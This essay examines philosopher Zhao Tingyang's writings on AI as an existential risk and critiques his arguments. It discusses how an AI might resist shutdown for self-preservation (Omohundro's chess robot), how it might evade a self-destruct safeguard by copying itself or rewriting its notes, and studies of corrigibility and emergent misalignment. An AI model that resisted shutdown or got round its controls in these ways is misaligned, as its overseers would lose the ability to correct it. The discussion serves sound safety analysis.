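# Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence and the risk of AI

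## Zhao Tingyang and the claim that AI is an existential problem

Zhao Tingyang, born in Guangdong in 1961, is a Chinese philosopher who writes on metaphysics, ethics and politics. He is a researcher and academician at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution in Beijing. In 2018 and 2019 he was a fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank with a centre at Peking University, according to *Zhao Tingyang*, the institute's notice of a lecture he gave there in March 2025 on AI and enlightenment. Readers abroad know him mostly for his modern version of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a proposal for a world political system that leaves nobody outside.

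Since 2018 Zhao has also written essays and a book on whether AI threatens human existence. He thinks it does, mainly because an AI could become a subject, rather than because machines are becoming more capable. A subject, in his sense, is a being that knows who it is, chooses freely and can question the rules it runs on. He argues that if such a being existed, people might survive and still lose whatever gave their existence its worth.

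### The writings, 2018 to 2026

Zhao's first text on the subject to reach English readers was a 2018 essay on the near-term and long-term worries that AI raises. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI policy, devoted an issue of the newsletter ChinAI to it. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide public to the risk from machines far more intelligent than people. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing in China. She called Zhao very influential and insightful, and said she often read him. In *What's left for us after AI?* (2026), the commentator Arnaud Bertrand ranked Zhao among China's most prominent philosophers but still assumed that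 Western readers had not come across him.

In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, published in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* in January 2019, Zhao argued that the danger of AI lies in its self-consciousness, not its capacity. He was also one of 17 contributors to a collection on AI and Chinese philosophy that Citic Press published in March 2020, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*. His chapter also appears in the English version, which Springer published in 2021.

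In 2022, the Commercial Press in Beijing published Zhao's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of ten chapters and 155 pages. Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, explains that the myth is the arrival of an AI that upsets humanity's position as the only subject, and the elegy is for what would then become of people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, spread soon after the book came out. In 2026, Zhao published a revised edition with new material, titled *When AI Thinks Independently: The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*.

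Zhao's *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities: When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2026) is now available in English. Routledge, which gives it a copyright date of 2027, describes it as the Chinese book *The Myth or Dirge of Artificial Intelligence*, another translation of the 2022 title. But it cannot be a simple translation of the 2022 text, because three of its nine chapters are under the heading "The ChatGPT Era". The other six, which include the essays of 2018 and 2019, are under "Before ChatGPT". This makes the book closer to the revised Chinese edition, whose new title also resembles the English subtitle.

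Zhao most recently explained his views in an interview with Chen Xue of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. The Chinese military news site 中国军网 reprinted it on 10 October 2026 as *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* (roughly, "Can AI gain subjectivity and truly surpass humans?"). He states several of his positions more plainly there than he had before, and at least one has shifted.

### AI as an "ontological event"

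Chen asked whether AI was another case of crying wolf, after the panics over trains, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Zhao replied that this time the wolf really has come. He calls AI an "ontological event", meaning a change in the way humans exist and not only in what they can do. His other examples are language, tools, agriculture and institutions, all from the beginnings of civilisation. He considers language the greatest of these because it gave people a world of ideas beyond their natural existence. He puts AI on the same level because humans are trying to make a second kind of intelligence that did not exist in the real world before.

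Zhao treats nuclear weapons as a dividing line in this history rather than listing them with language and farming. From then on, he says, technological revolutions began to break the rational principle of avoiding risk, because people were inventing things they could not control. AI breaks this principle too, and it is also an ontological event, so it worries him more than nuclear weapons do. Its special risk is that it may lead to a subjectivity higher than the human one, which would reduce people to the level of animals.

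Calling AI existential is partly a forecast, since by Zhao's own account no AI is yet a subject, whereas language and agriculture are on his list because of what they did over thousands of years. Someone who doubts that machines will ever become subjects can therefore accept everything Zhao says about language and still regard AI as only a very large change in what people can do.

How far off the event is depends on what counts as AI. In the *Guangming Daily* interview, Zhao distinguishes three kinds. Specialised AI does one kind of work, such as mathematics, programming or engineering. It can be arbitrarily strong within its field, and he considers it the best and safest kind. General AI would be the command system that interprets and coordinates all the separate abilities, "the ability to manage abilities". He says it does not exist yet, and thinks it would require a large language model,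 a world model (a system that learns how its surroundings behave) and some large model of consciousness. Super AI is an AI that has become an independent subject. He guesses that its distinguishing features would be creativity and the capacity to reflect on its own thinking.

Zhao's "super AI" is easily confused with "superintelligence", which commonly means an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, conscious or not. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) follows this common usage when it states that superintelligence "may develop self-awareness", which makes self-awareness possible but not required. Zhao defines super AI by self-awareness, so a system could outdo every mathematician and still not qualify. He grants in the interview that AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve, but he attributes this to very fast learning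 from experience, with no subject behind it. His definition seems to have narrowed over time. In the 2022 book, as Zhou reports it, super AI had to surpass general AI in function and also be self-conscious. In 2026 he mentions only the independent subject.

In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues on grounds close to Zhao's against the usual view that narrow, general and super AI lie on a single scale of rising ability. Yang sees breaks in AI's development: a technical one where a tool becomes an agent, a philosophical one where the agent becomes a subject of knowledge, and an ontological one that Yang describes as an "upgrade of existence", a phrase that also appears in the title of Zhao's 2018 essay. If there are such breaks, even careful measurements of ability won't show how near the last one is.

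### The near-term worries of 2018

The 2018 essay starts with more familiar problems. Ding lists four: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the estrangement of people from one another, and AI weapons. Zhao distinguishes the self-driving car paradox from the trolley problem, the old puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. On unemployment, Zhao adds that Marx failed to predict high technology.

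Zhao ranks all of these below the long-term worry, chiefly because in each of them AI is still a tool. A self-driving car is a useful machine however awkward its choices, and he holds that people can control any machine without self-awareness. He is also less worried about unemployment because industrialisation, automation and the internet each destroyed jobs and then created others. He expects AI to do the same, though the experience of working would not come back.

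The ranking suits cars and jobs better than it suits AI weapons and estrangement. AI weapons could do harm that nobody survives to correct, and it is odd to class them as a near-term problem when the bomb marks the point where technology escaped human control. Estrangement fits even less well. Zhao thinks that once a technical system supplies every service, people will no longer need each other, so they will lose interest in each other and lose much of what made their lives matter. None of this requires a self-aware machine, yet it makes up most of what he now describes as the long-term danger.

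### Extinction, or survival without a future

An "existential" problem can be one in which AI destroys humanity, or one in which people go on living, perhaps in great comfort, but their lives lose meaning and they no longer shape the future. Zhao has worried about both outcomes, though his emphasis has shifted. The English-language debate also includes both, since Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe along with extinction. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, notes that scholars discuss superintelligence under different names: philosophers speak of an "existential problem", social scientists of "ontological risk" and scientists of "catastrophic risk".

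Physical danger is prominent in Zhao's early texts. In the 2018 essay, as Ding summarises it, Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk and calls for baseline safety conditions, including an energy supply so large that humans and machines need not compete for it. The 2022 book, Zhou reports, opens with the prospect of "de-existence", in which an AI with free will could rewrite its own programs and the norms of society to suit its own interests, and put the existence of humanity at risk. But Zhao was also concerned about loss of meaning well before ChatGPT, arguing that even a benevolent super AI would leave people alive but spiritually bereft, because they would no longer be sovereign over their own existence.

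Zhao's emphasis has shifted by the October 2026 interview. He says there that AI will most probably not exterminate humanity, and he attributes the fear that it will to an old, half-conscious dread of demons and monsters. He argues that human thought is the richest source of content an AI has, so an AI that wiped people out would lose that source and be "bored to death". He concedes that world models will in time produce resources of their own, but says human ones will remain the best.

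The remark about monsters is a weak argument, because the origin of a fear does not determine whether it is justified. Zhao's own condition about energy also gives a reason for conflict that does not involve monsters. The boredom argument deserves a closer look because much of his new calm depends on it.

Taken literally, the boredom argument works only for an AI that minds monotony, which Zhao's definition of a subject doesn't guarantee. He asks for self-consciousness with free will, systematic knowledge, creativity and the ability to examine one's own thinking, and a being could have all of these and be content with monotony. In his 2019 paper, he also held that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, since all hostility grows out of desires and values. An AI that craves stimulation has at least one desire, so it already has what Zhao took to be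 the root of hostility. If super AI has no desires, boredom gives it no reason to spare anyone.

Part of the argument can be kept without the psychology, because an AI might need people as a source of fresh information whether or not it feels anything. There is some technical support for this, since models that learn from machine-made text can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Yang lists a proposal, which he calls controversial, to cause model collapse deliberately by feeding models synthetic data, in order to slow the development of superintelligence. Zhao himself expects world models to learn directly from the world, which would make AI less dependent on people. But he adds that an AI might translate human experience without ever having it, in which case living people would still offer something it could not make for itself.

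An AI that wanted human ideas would have a reason to keep some humans, or the most interesting ones, or possibly just their archives. Zhao says that creation means raising new problems and concepts out of nothing, whereas rearranging what is already known is "work", and that most human thinking is work. On that view, most people add little that an AI could not produce itself. The best reply on his behalf is that an AI might also value the variety of human experience, which does need a large population. But this would give the AI a reason to maintain a population without giving it a reason to protect any particular person. It also would not rule out a great deal of cruelty, since cruelty produces new experiences too.

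The argument also does not apply to a superintelligence that is not a subject. Such a system cannot be bored, and the loss of good conversation would play no part if it killed people as a side effect of some task or on a government's orders. Zhao's case for thinking extinction improbable covers only deliberate extermination by a conscious AI that understands what it would be giving up, while his readers are likely to have a wider range of disasters in mind.

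### Dual subjects, and dying of good things

Zhao expects a world of "dual subjects" rather than extinction. In this world, humans and AI are both subjects, and neither is merely the other's tool. It would begin at what he calls the singularity, the point at which an AI becomes able to reflect on its own consciousness. He allows that there might be more than two kinds of subject. He describes the result as a complementary equilibrium, but he does not recommend it. He says humans would probably lose their future and keep only a "future without futurity", which would be the true end of history.

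His account of how technology changes people's position shows why. Technology starts as their tool, then becomes a system that runs their lives, with people as its users. The last danger is that they end up supplying it with resources. This is in tension with the boredom argument, in which AI has a reason to keep humans alive because they supply it with material. The role that saves people from extinction is the one Zhao regards as the lowest. The arrangement may also be unstable, since he believes that modern life is already dulling people's sensitivity to problems and their creativity, and people who have lost their future would presumably have even less to offer.

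Zhao also warns, in a passage Bertrand quotes, that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates", whereas people can at least fight the bad consequences. The idea predates current systems, since the chapter "Good Things Can Be More Deadly Than Bad Things" is in the part of the English volume from before ChatGPT. The publisher's description of the book gives two related political forecasts: a high likelihood of a new despotism in which "service is power", and a less than 50% chance that civilisation regresses.

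Chen suggested to Zhao that people without labour or striving might "lose happiness in happiness", a phrase from the book. Zhao answered that all entertainment soon grows dull, and that this was why Marx took labour to be the essence of man, since work seems to be the one thing people can do for ever without tiring of it. He also thinks no one can halt these technologies, because people will adopt whatever saves effort or gives pleasure. In Zhao's account, boredom therefore both keeps the machines from killing people and ruins the lives of the people they spare.

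This claim about people is open to doubt. Plenty of workers find their work boring, and chess players did not give up the game when computers began to beat them. Friendship, worship and raising children are neither paid labour nor entertainment, and they hold people's attention for a lifetime. Bertrand draws a more basic doubt from the Chinese tradition, suggesting that the fear of becoming useless may rest on the false premise that a person's worth depends on being useful. In an old Daoist story, a tree outlives its neighbours because nobody has a use for it. Zhao could answer that estrangement is the deeper harm, and that a perfect service system would wear away friendship and family too. That is a serious reply, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, and he gives little evidence for it.

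In the interview, Zhao advises building only specialised AI, not general AI, and not developing creativity or self-reflection in machines, so that humans continue to lead and decide. If people followed this advice, it would prevent dual subjects. It would do much less to stop people dying of good things, because enough specialised systems, none of them aware of anything, could supply nearly all of the comforts he fears.

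## Why Zhao locates the danger in self-consciousness

Zhao's advice to build only specialised AI makes sense if a machine's abilities are not what makes it dangerous. He argued for this in his 2019 paper, where Zhao traces the danger of AI to its self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". The third chapter of the 2022 book makes the same case, as does the chapter of Zhao's English volume titled "How Could AI Self-Consciousness Be Possible?" The argument has three premises:

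1. An AI that only works within the rules its makers gave it does not threaten humanity's place, however capable it is.
2. An AI that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake that system with new rules.
3. If the AI also invented a general-purpose language, equal in capacity to human natural language, it could reinterpret, rebuild and redefine every program it runs.

Zhao concludes that such an AI could do anything it wanted, and that people should therefore worry about reflection and not about skill.

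A chess program can describe any position on the board and may find moves that no grandmaster would, but its notation cannot express the question of why anyone should want to win. English can express that question, as well as questions about English itself. Zhao's own example of this is the dictionary, which explains the words of a language in that same language. A machine with such a language could state its own rules, consider them like any other topic, and write different ones.

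### Self-consciousness, subjectivity and the singularity

Qin Zizhong (2022), in *人工智能的心智及其限度* (roughly, "The mind of AI and its limits"), quotes the 2019 paper's explanation of what a self-conscious mind can do. Such a mind can express each thing and everything, so whatever exists can become an object of thought. It can also make itself an object of thought, and so discover the rules and limits of its own thinking.

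By 2026 Zhao had changed his definition of self-consciousness. In the interview that 中国军网 reprinted, he defines it as knowing who one is, with independent free will and free choice. It is now one of four parts of subjectivity. The others are creativity, systematic knowledge (being able to explain, reason and prove things true or false within a system) and reflexivity, the "meta-intelligence" used to question whether any system of knowledge, including one's own, is reasonable. The ability to examine one's own rules, which was half of self-consciousness in 2019, now belongs to reflexivity, so the AI that Zhao earlier warned of as self-conscious is one he would now call reflexive.

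Zhao now also defines the singularity as a breakthrough in reflexivity. Chen Xue, the interviewer, had mentioned a well-known forecast that it will arrive in 2045 and transform human abilities. Zhao answered that without such a breakthrough, no amount of computing power would count as a singularity. He offered no date. He said that humans do not know how their own consciousness became reflexive, and that AI knows even less.

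This makes the singularity very hard to foresee. Qin, who broadly accepts Zhao's definition, complains that Zhao describes human self-consciousness without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. The 2026 definitions do not explain either point.

### The Turing-machine limit

Zhao thinks the computers he discussed in his early essays could not reflect on themselves because they were Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. It can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. According to Zhou, Zhao holds in the 2022 book that AI of this kind cannot deal effectively with self-reference or infinity, and that only a "super Turing machine", with subjectivity and free will, could change its own programs to suit itself.

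The simplest case of self-reference is the sentence "This sentence is false." If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. A program that tried to settle the matter by following these steps would never stop, whereas a person notices the loop, calls the sentence a paradox and moves on. Zhao thinks this ability to put hopeless questions aside protects people. His example involving infinity is the last digit of pi, which he expects a Turing machine to go on calculating forever.

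This is wrong as a claim about what Turing machines can do. A programmer can write a program that prints its own complete text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that, for any computation that can be run on a program's text, some program runs that computation on its own text. Programs can also detect loops and stop, and current chatbots can explain the liar sentence. Infinity is no barrier either, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is finite, but it shows that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions for any n above 2. A computer can check a finite proof without going through the cases one by one.

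Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this.

Zhao also appeals to Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 found a way to code statements about arithmetic as numbers. Gödel used it to build an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". Zhao argues that this sentence did not arise from arithmetic itself, because Gödel had to impose the self-reference from outside. That is true, but Gödel could do so only because statements about arithmetic could already be expressed within arithmetic. Qin goes further than Zhao and infers from Gödel's theorem that people will keep an overall lead over AI, on the grounds that an AI is a formal system and no sufficiently strong formal system captures every truth. The inference works only if people are free of the same limit, and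 Gödel's proof does not cover people.

The remaining claim, about initiative, is that a system may be able to refer to its rules without ever having occasion to doubt them. This is much more plausible than the claim about Turing machines, but it is a guess about how machines will behave, and no theorem supports it.

### How Zhao thinks language models work

Zhao's 2026 account of language models starts from an old philosophical dispute. Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience, while their opponents hold that the mind can establish universal and necessary truths on its own. Zhao says in the interview that nine out of ten people who like philosophy side with the opponents. He says they underrated experience because humans have too little data and calculate too slowly to get much out of it, but AI has neither limitation. He divides AI's thinking into three steps and associates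 each with a mathematician.

The first is compression, in the sense used by Andrey Kolmogorov, who measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program ("print 01 five hundred times") can produce a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a program that produces the results of a thousand coin tosses usually can't be much shorter than the list itself. Zhao thinks that understanding a thing means finding its most economical description, because that description reveals its structure. In this sense a language model understands how words relate to one another, though it does not know what they refer to. He thinks it speaks more correctly than at least 95% of people.

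Zhao next turns to prediction, which he links to Andrey Markov. In a Markov chain, the probability of each step depends only on the present state, not on how the process got there. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text. This fits Markov's scheme if all of that text counts as the present state, and Zhao does speak of turning all data into "current data".

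The last step is correction, after Thomas Bayes, whose rule tells a gambler how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded so that it lands heads 80% of the time, and the gambler starts out 10% confident that it is loaded. It lands heads. A loaded coin would do this with probability 0.8 and a fair one with probability 0.5, so the new confidence is

(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.53, or about 15%.

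One toss has hardly changed the gambler's estimate, but after five heads in a row it is about 54%, and after ten it is about 92%. The estimate rises only because the gambler has more experience, since the rule stays the same. That is why speed matters so much to Zhao. According to a Chinese proverb, each fall into a ditch brings one piece of wisdom, and at that rate, he says, people would not gain much in ten thousand years. He puns on the Chinese words for "one" and "a hundred million", which sound alike, to say that AI may fall into a hundred million ditches in a day and gain a hundred million pieces of wisdom.

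Zhao's account is technically imprecise. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov's measure in general, and a language model does not apply Bayes's rule as it trains. Training gradually adjusts billions of numerical settings to make the model's predictions more accurate. Zhao also leaves out the long chains of reasoning that current models write before they answer. Still, he is right on the main point that learning from examples has gone much further than most philosophers expected.

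In 2019, as Qin reads him, Zhao thought that the ability to use language must completely reveal the secret of human self-consciousness. Within a few years, machines could discuss anything in ordinary Chinese or English, including their own instructions. By the 2019 standard they should be close to self-consciousness, but Zhao does not think they are. He argues that AI has the code without the codebook, meaning that it has worked out how the signs fit together but not what world they describe. He thinks future world models may write their own codebook and probably invent a language for their own experience.

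So Zhao no longer thinks a full language is enough for self-consciousness, because the language must also connect with a world. Qin doubts that a full language is necessary, and argues that a machine might become self-conscious with a language that can express enough things but not everything. Neither says how much would be enough, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the question.

### Deduction, and the posing of problems

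Zhao concludes from his account of learning that AI cannot deduce. He thinks it infers from experience and corrects itself endlessly, and that with unlimited data it can come arbitrarily close to the necessity of a proof. This is how he explains AI's successes with long-unsolved mathematical problems.

Machine-checked proofs count heavily against him here, and AI was writing them well before the interview. AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from what came before. Each step of a proof that passes follows necessarily, which makes the proof a deduction rather than an approximation of one. More experience would not have produced the same thing, just as trillions of failed attempts to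 find a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would not have proved it.

Mathematicians guess their way to a proof and check it afterwards, much as the AI guesses at the steps and a program checks them. Zhao could reply that only the checking program deduces, but then people would hardly ever deduce, and he would lose the contrast he wants to draw between human and machine.

Fast trial and error does not explain the guesses very well either. If each step of a proof had only ten plausible moves, a thirty-step proof would be one of 10³⁰ candidates, far too many for any computer to try. Something in the system's training has to guide its search.

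Zhao's other claim, that AI cannot yet pose new problems or concepts, holds up better. Solving a problem that people posed does not count against it. Zhao himself predicted some years ago that AI would one day answer questions such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because humans had already put their own thinking into them. A surprising answer is harder for him to explain. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. The move looks like a new idea, even if it answers an old question, yet Zhao would have to call it mere "work" with existing materials.

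Even the claim about problems is too strong if taken literally. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program, Graffiti, that produced conjectures about graphs, and other mathematicians published proofs of some of them. Machines can produce thousands of new questions, but judging which ones deserve years of work is a different skill, and probably closer to what Zhao means by posing a problem. Graffiti does not refute that version of his claim, but he makes the claim only about present-day AI and gives no reason why machines could not learn the skill.

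### Danger without a subject

Even if Zhao is right that no present system reflects on itself, these systems could still be dangerous, because according to a well-known argument, a machine does not need a self to do harm.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire some, no matter who owns it. Bostrom made the point more general in *Superintelligence*. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that a few means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, serve nearly all goals. The machine doesn't need to be conscious for this to happen. It only has to predict the results of its actions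 and choose the ones that serve its goal.

Omohundro's chess robot must represent itself in a minimal sense to work out what would happen to its chess if it were switched off. Zhao might call this the beginning of self-consciousness. But the robot never asks whether chess is worth playing, and Omohundro argues that it would guard against any change to its goal, because it would win fewer games if it lost interest in chess. For Omohundro, the danger is that a machine will keep to its rules too faithfully, whereas Zhao fears that it will throw them off.

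Qin's proposed test for self-consciousness would be quite good at finding machines that protect themselves, but much less good at finding machines that know who they are. He imagines a robot forest ranger that scores each action by what it adds to the goal and what it takes away from the robot. One action adds 10 points towards the goal but destroys the robot's program, a loss of 10. Another adds 6 with a loss of 1. In Qin's view, a robot that always picks the first has no self-consciousness. Later the robot must choose between an action that adds 5 and does it no harm, and one that adds 8 but damages its hardware, a loss of 3. The totals are equal. If the robot has learned to prefer the harmless action without being programmed to, Qin concludes that it is aware of its own value, at least in how it functions. But Omohundro's chess robot could pass the test simply because a damaged robot plays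 worse chess later on.

Zhao can defend his premise by taking "humanity's place" to mean being the only subject in the world. A machine that is not a subject cannot take that place, so Omohundro's robot is no objection. But this makes the premise true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether a capable machine might seize resources or kill people. In the 2019 paper Zhao goes further and denies that the danger comes from capacity at all. He relies here on his belief that people can control any machine without self-awareness, which Omohundro and Bostrom dispute. Their argument assumes a machine that pursues one goal consistently and plans far ahead, and not every AI is like that. Even so, it shows that Zhao needs a separate argument that people can control such machines, and he does not give one.

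### Remaking a system without reflecting on it

The idea that reflection would let an AI remake its own system faces another difficulty, because the remaking has already begun. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Each generation of models helps to build the next, and models can do this without reflecting on what they are.

The best reply is that a model can revise a program without questioning its goals. A model that speeds up training code is serving a purpose that an engineer gave it. Zhao's definition of reflexivity supports this reply, since it requires a mind to judge whether a whole system is reasonable, which is much more than fixing a bug. Qin's imagined robot also illustrates the difference, because its programmers let it adjust some of its goals while others stay fixed.

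The distinction is sound, but it does not fully support Zhao's argument. An AI's goals can change without anyone questioning them. Training shapes what a model tends to pursue, so a flaw in training code that an AI wrote and no person read closely could give the next model aims nobody chose. That model could harm people even though no AI had rebelled.

A flaw in training has no purpose, and engineers who notice its effects can look for the cause and try to undo it. However, an AI that had examined and rejected its rules would have reasons for its new ones, and it might defend them against anyone who tried to restore the old ones.

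## Whether a self-aware AI could be controlled

Zhao has little confidence in any method of making AI safe, including his own. In his recommendation of Yang's 2026 book on superintelligence, he warned that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He has still proposed two technical safeguards and one rule about what to build. He rejects value alignment, the approach most laboratories rely on.

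### Enough energy for everyone

The energy condition in Zhao's 2018 essay is meant to remove competition over resources. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Ding gives the example of extremely efficient solar power.

This makes sense for an AI whose wants have a limit. If it needs a fixed amount of electricity, a large enough supply leaves it nothing to gain by taking anyone else's. But if it aims to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, more power always lets it calculate more digits. The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of energy. A machine economy that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year would need all of that sunlight in 13 years, including the light that crops grow in. The sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches the Earth, which would allow another 31 years of doubling.

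People also fight over things other than resources. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points to religious wars and struggles for recognition. Xia expects machines with their own values to have similar conflicts with people and each other, which more electricity would not settle.

Xia shares Zhao's worry about competition and borrows the ecological principle that when two species occupy the same niche, one may die out. Xia therefore suggests that machines could prefer deserts while people keep the sunny plains, and that humans could produce the electricity machines run on. This last idea conflicts with Zhao's condition that energy be so plentiful that nobody has to fight for it, because Xia wants machines to go on needing people. An AI with its own boundless supply would have less reason to attack anyone, but people would lose one of their few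 means of restraining it.

### A bomb in the program

The 2018 essay also proposes what Ding calls a "self-destruction bomb", which would go off if an AI tried to modify its own programming. Zhou reports that the second chapter of the 2022 book keeps the idea as a safeguard against super AI.

The proposal follows from Zhao's diagnosis. The bomb goes off if the AI tries to rewrite its rules, so nobody has to notice the danger in time. Engineers could build a crude version now with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file almost certainly changes the string. A separate chip could store the approved program's string, recompute the string from the current program every second, and wipe the machine if the two differed.

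It is hard to decide what counts as the program. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short and seldom changes. The system's knowledge and tendencies depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A bomb triggered only by changes to the code would miss nearly all the changes that matter, but one triggered by changes to the weights would destroy the system the first time it learned something. Developers can avoid this by freezing the weights before release, as they do with most chatbots, but an agent with frozen weights can still write notes and read them later. If it writes "treat the spending limit as advice", its behaviour may change while the hash of its program stays the same.

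The bomb would therefore have to respond to what a change means. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it has some given property of behaviour, such as never sending money without permission. A cautious inspector can avoid the problem by rejecting every change that comes without a proof of safety, though this also rejects many harmless changes. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, favours something similar. He told a forum at Tsinghua University in June 2025 that general AI should meet a mathematical standard of safety at every step, according to a report in *China Youth Daily* (李, 2025). Someone would still have to write that standard, and a requirement such as "stay loyal to the purposes people gave you" is hard to express in mathematics.

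Zhao's own theory makes the problem worse, because his super AI would have a language in which it could redefine every program it runs. It could leave the rule against self-modification untouched and decide that building an improved copy on another computer does not count. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ACI 5 From Human AI Co Evolution to the Evolution of Value*, argues more generally that a superintelligence able to rewrite its code could easily break any defence designed by its inferior predecessor. This overstates how easy it would be, since intelligence alone does not stop a chip from cutting the power, and the AI would have to find out about the bomb before it first tried to modify itself. However, it could find out without modifying anything, for instance by reading Zhao's work.

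The bomb would also endanger people. If a hospital or an electricity grid depended on the AI, anyone who altered one line of its program could shut down the whole service, so the owners would have a good reason to disarm the bomb.

### Why a machine might accept an off switch

Zhao's bomb is supposed to work regardless of what the AI wants. Computer scientists who study shutdown have mostly looked for a design that gives the AI no reason to resist.

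Nate Soares and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), considered an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI gains more from its task than from being shut down, it has a reason to resist shutdown, like Omohundro's chess robot. If it gains more from being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself. One proposed solution is to make the two outcomes equally valuable to the AI. If it expects 100 points from its task and none from shutdown, the designers award it 100 points whenever someone presses the button. The AI then has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. It would not give up even one point to repair the button or to install a button in the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

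Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which relies on the AI being unsure what people want. Imagine a robot considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. The owner knows which it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide:

- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
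- switching itself off is worth 0
- waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the action if it is bad

A robot that cares only about what is good for its owner will wait for the owner to decide. But if the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot does better to act alone when *e* is above 0.4. Waiting also has no advantage if the robot is certain what the owner wants.

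This explains why an obedient machine might accept correction, but it does not cover Zhao's super AI. The robot waits because its owner's good is its only goal and the owner knows something it does not. An AI that had freely chosen other goals would have no such reason to wait. At most, designers might give an AI the right goal before it became a subject and hope that it kept that goal.

Companies now use both external controls and rules of conduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Microsoft's draft code for its own models, which *THE Journal* described in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

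### The case against value alignment

At the Tsinghua forum, Yao called AI alignment an urgent task. Zhao began his talk by asking whether AI needed to align with humans at all. He said that humans have done all the bad things on Earth, while no other living thing has done harm beyond its biological needs. Li reports that the audience laughed.

The news site The Paper published an edited text of the talk on 4 July 2025 as 人工智能的伦理与思维之限 (roughly, "The limits of AI's ethics and thinking"), and nfultz (2026) posted an English version of its main passage on a discussion forum. Zhao says that human nature is "selfish, greedy, and cruel". AI lacks the selfish genes of living things, so he thinks it is closer to the old Chinese idea of a nature that is originally good. If people align AI with their own values, it may learn to be dangerous by imitating them. He therefore says alignment carries "a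 risk of human species suicide". Bertrand quotes a stronger version, in which alignment "may very well be a suicidal mistake".

The claim that AI starts out good is the weakest part of this argument. The idea goes back to Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, who argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that goodness grows out of such feelings. An AI without selfish genes may lack this alarm as well as greed, and a machine that is indifferent to the child isn't good by nature.

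Language models also do not start out innocent. Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of human writing, including lies, threats and propaganda, and only later train it to be helpful and honest. Most of the imitation Zhao fears therefore happens before alignment begins, so skipping alignment would leave the model with more of humanity's bad habits.

Zhao is right, though, that bad examples can do a lot of damage. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang (2026) cite a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues as evidence that alignment is fragile. Betley's team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humans. This did not happen when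 the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the kind of assistant in the first examples, one that would supply such code secretly, seems to have made the difference.

### Copying people and following their ideals

Zhao also conflates what people do with what they value. A thief can sincerely teach his children not to steal if he hopes they will turn out better than he did. Similarly, an AI could follow the values people teach it without copying their behavior.

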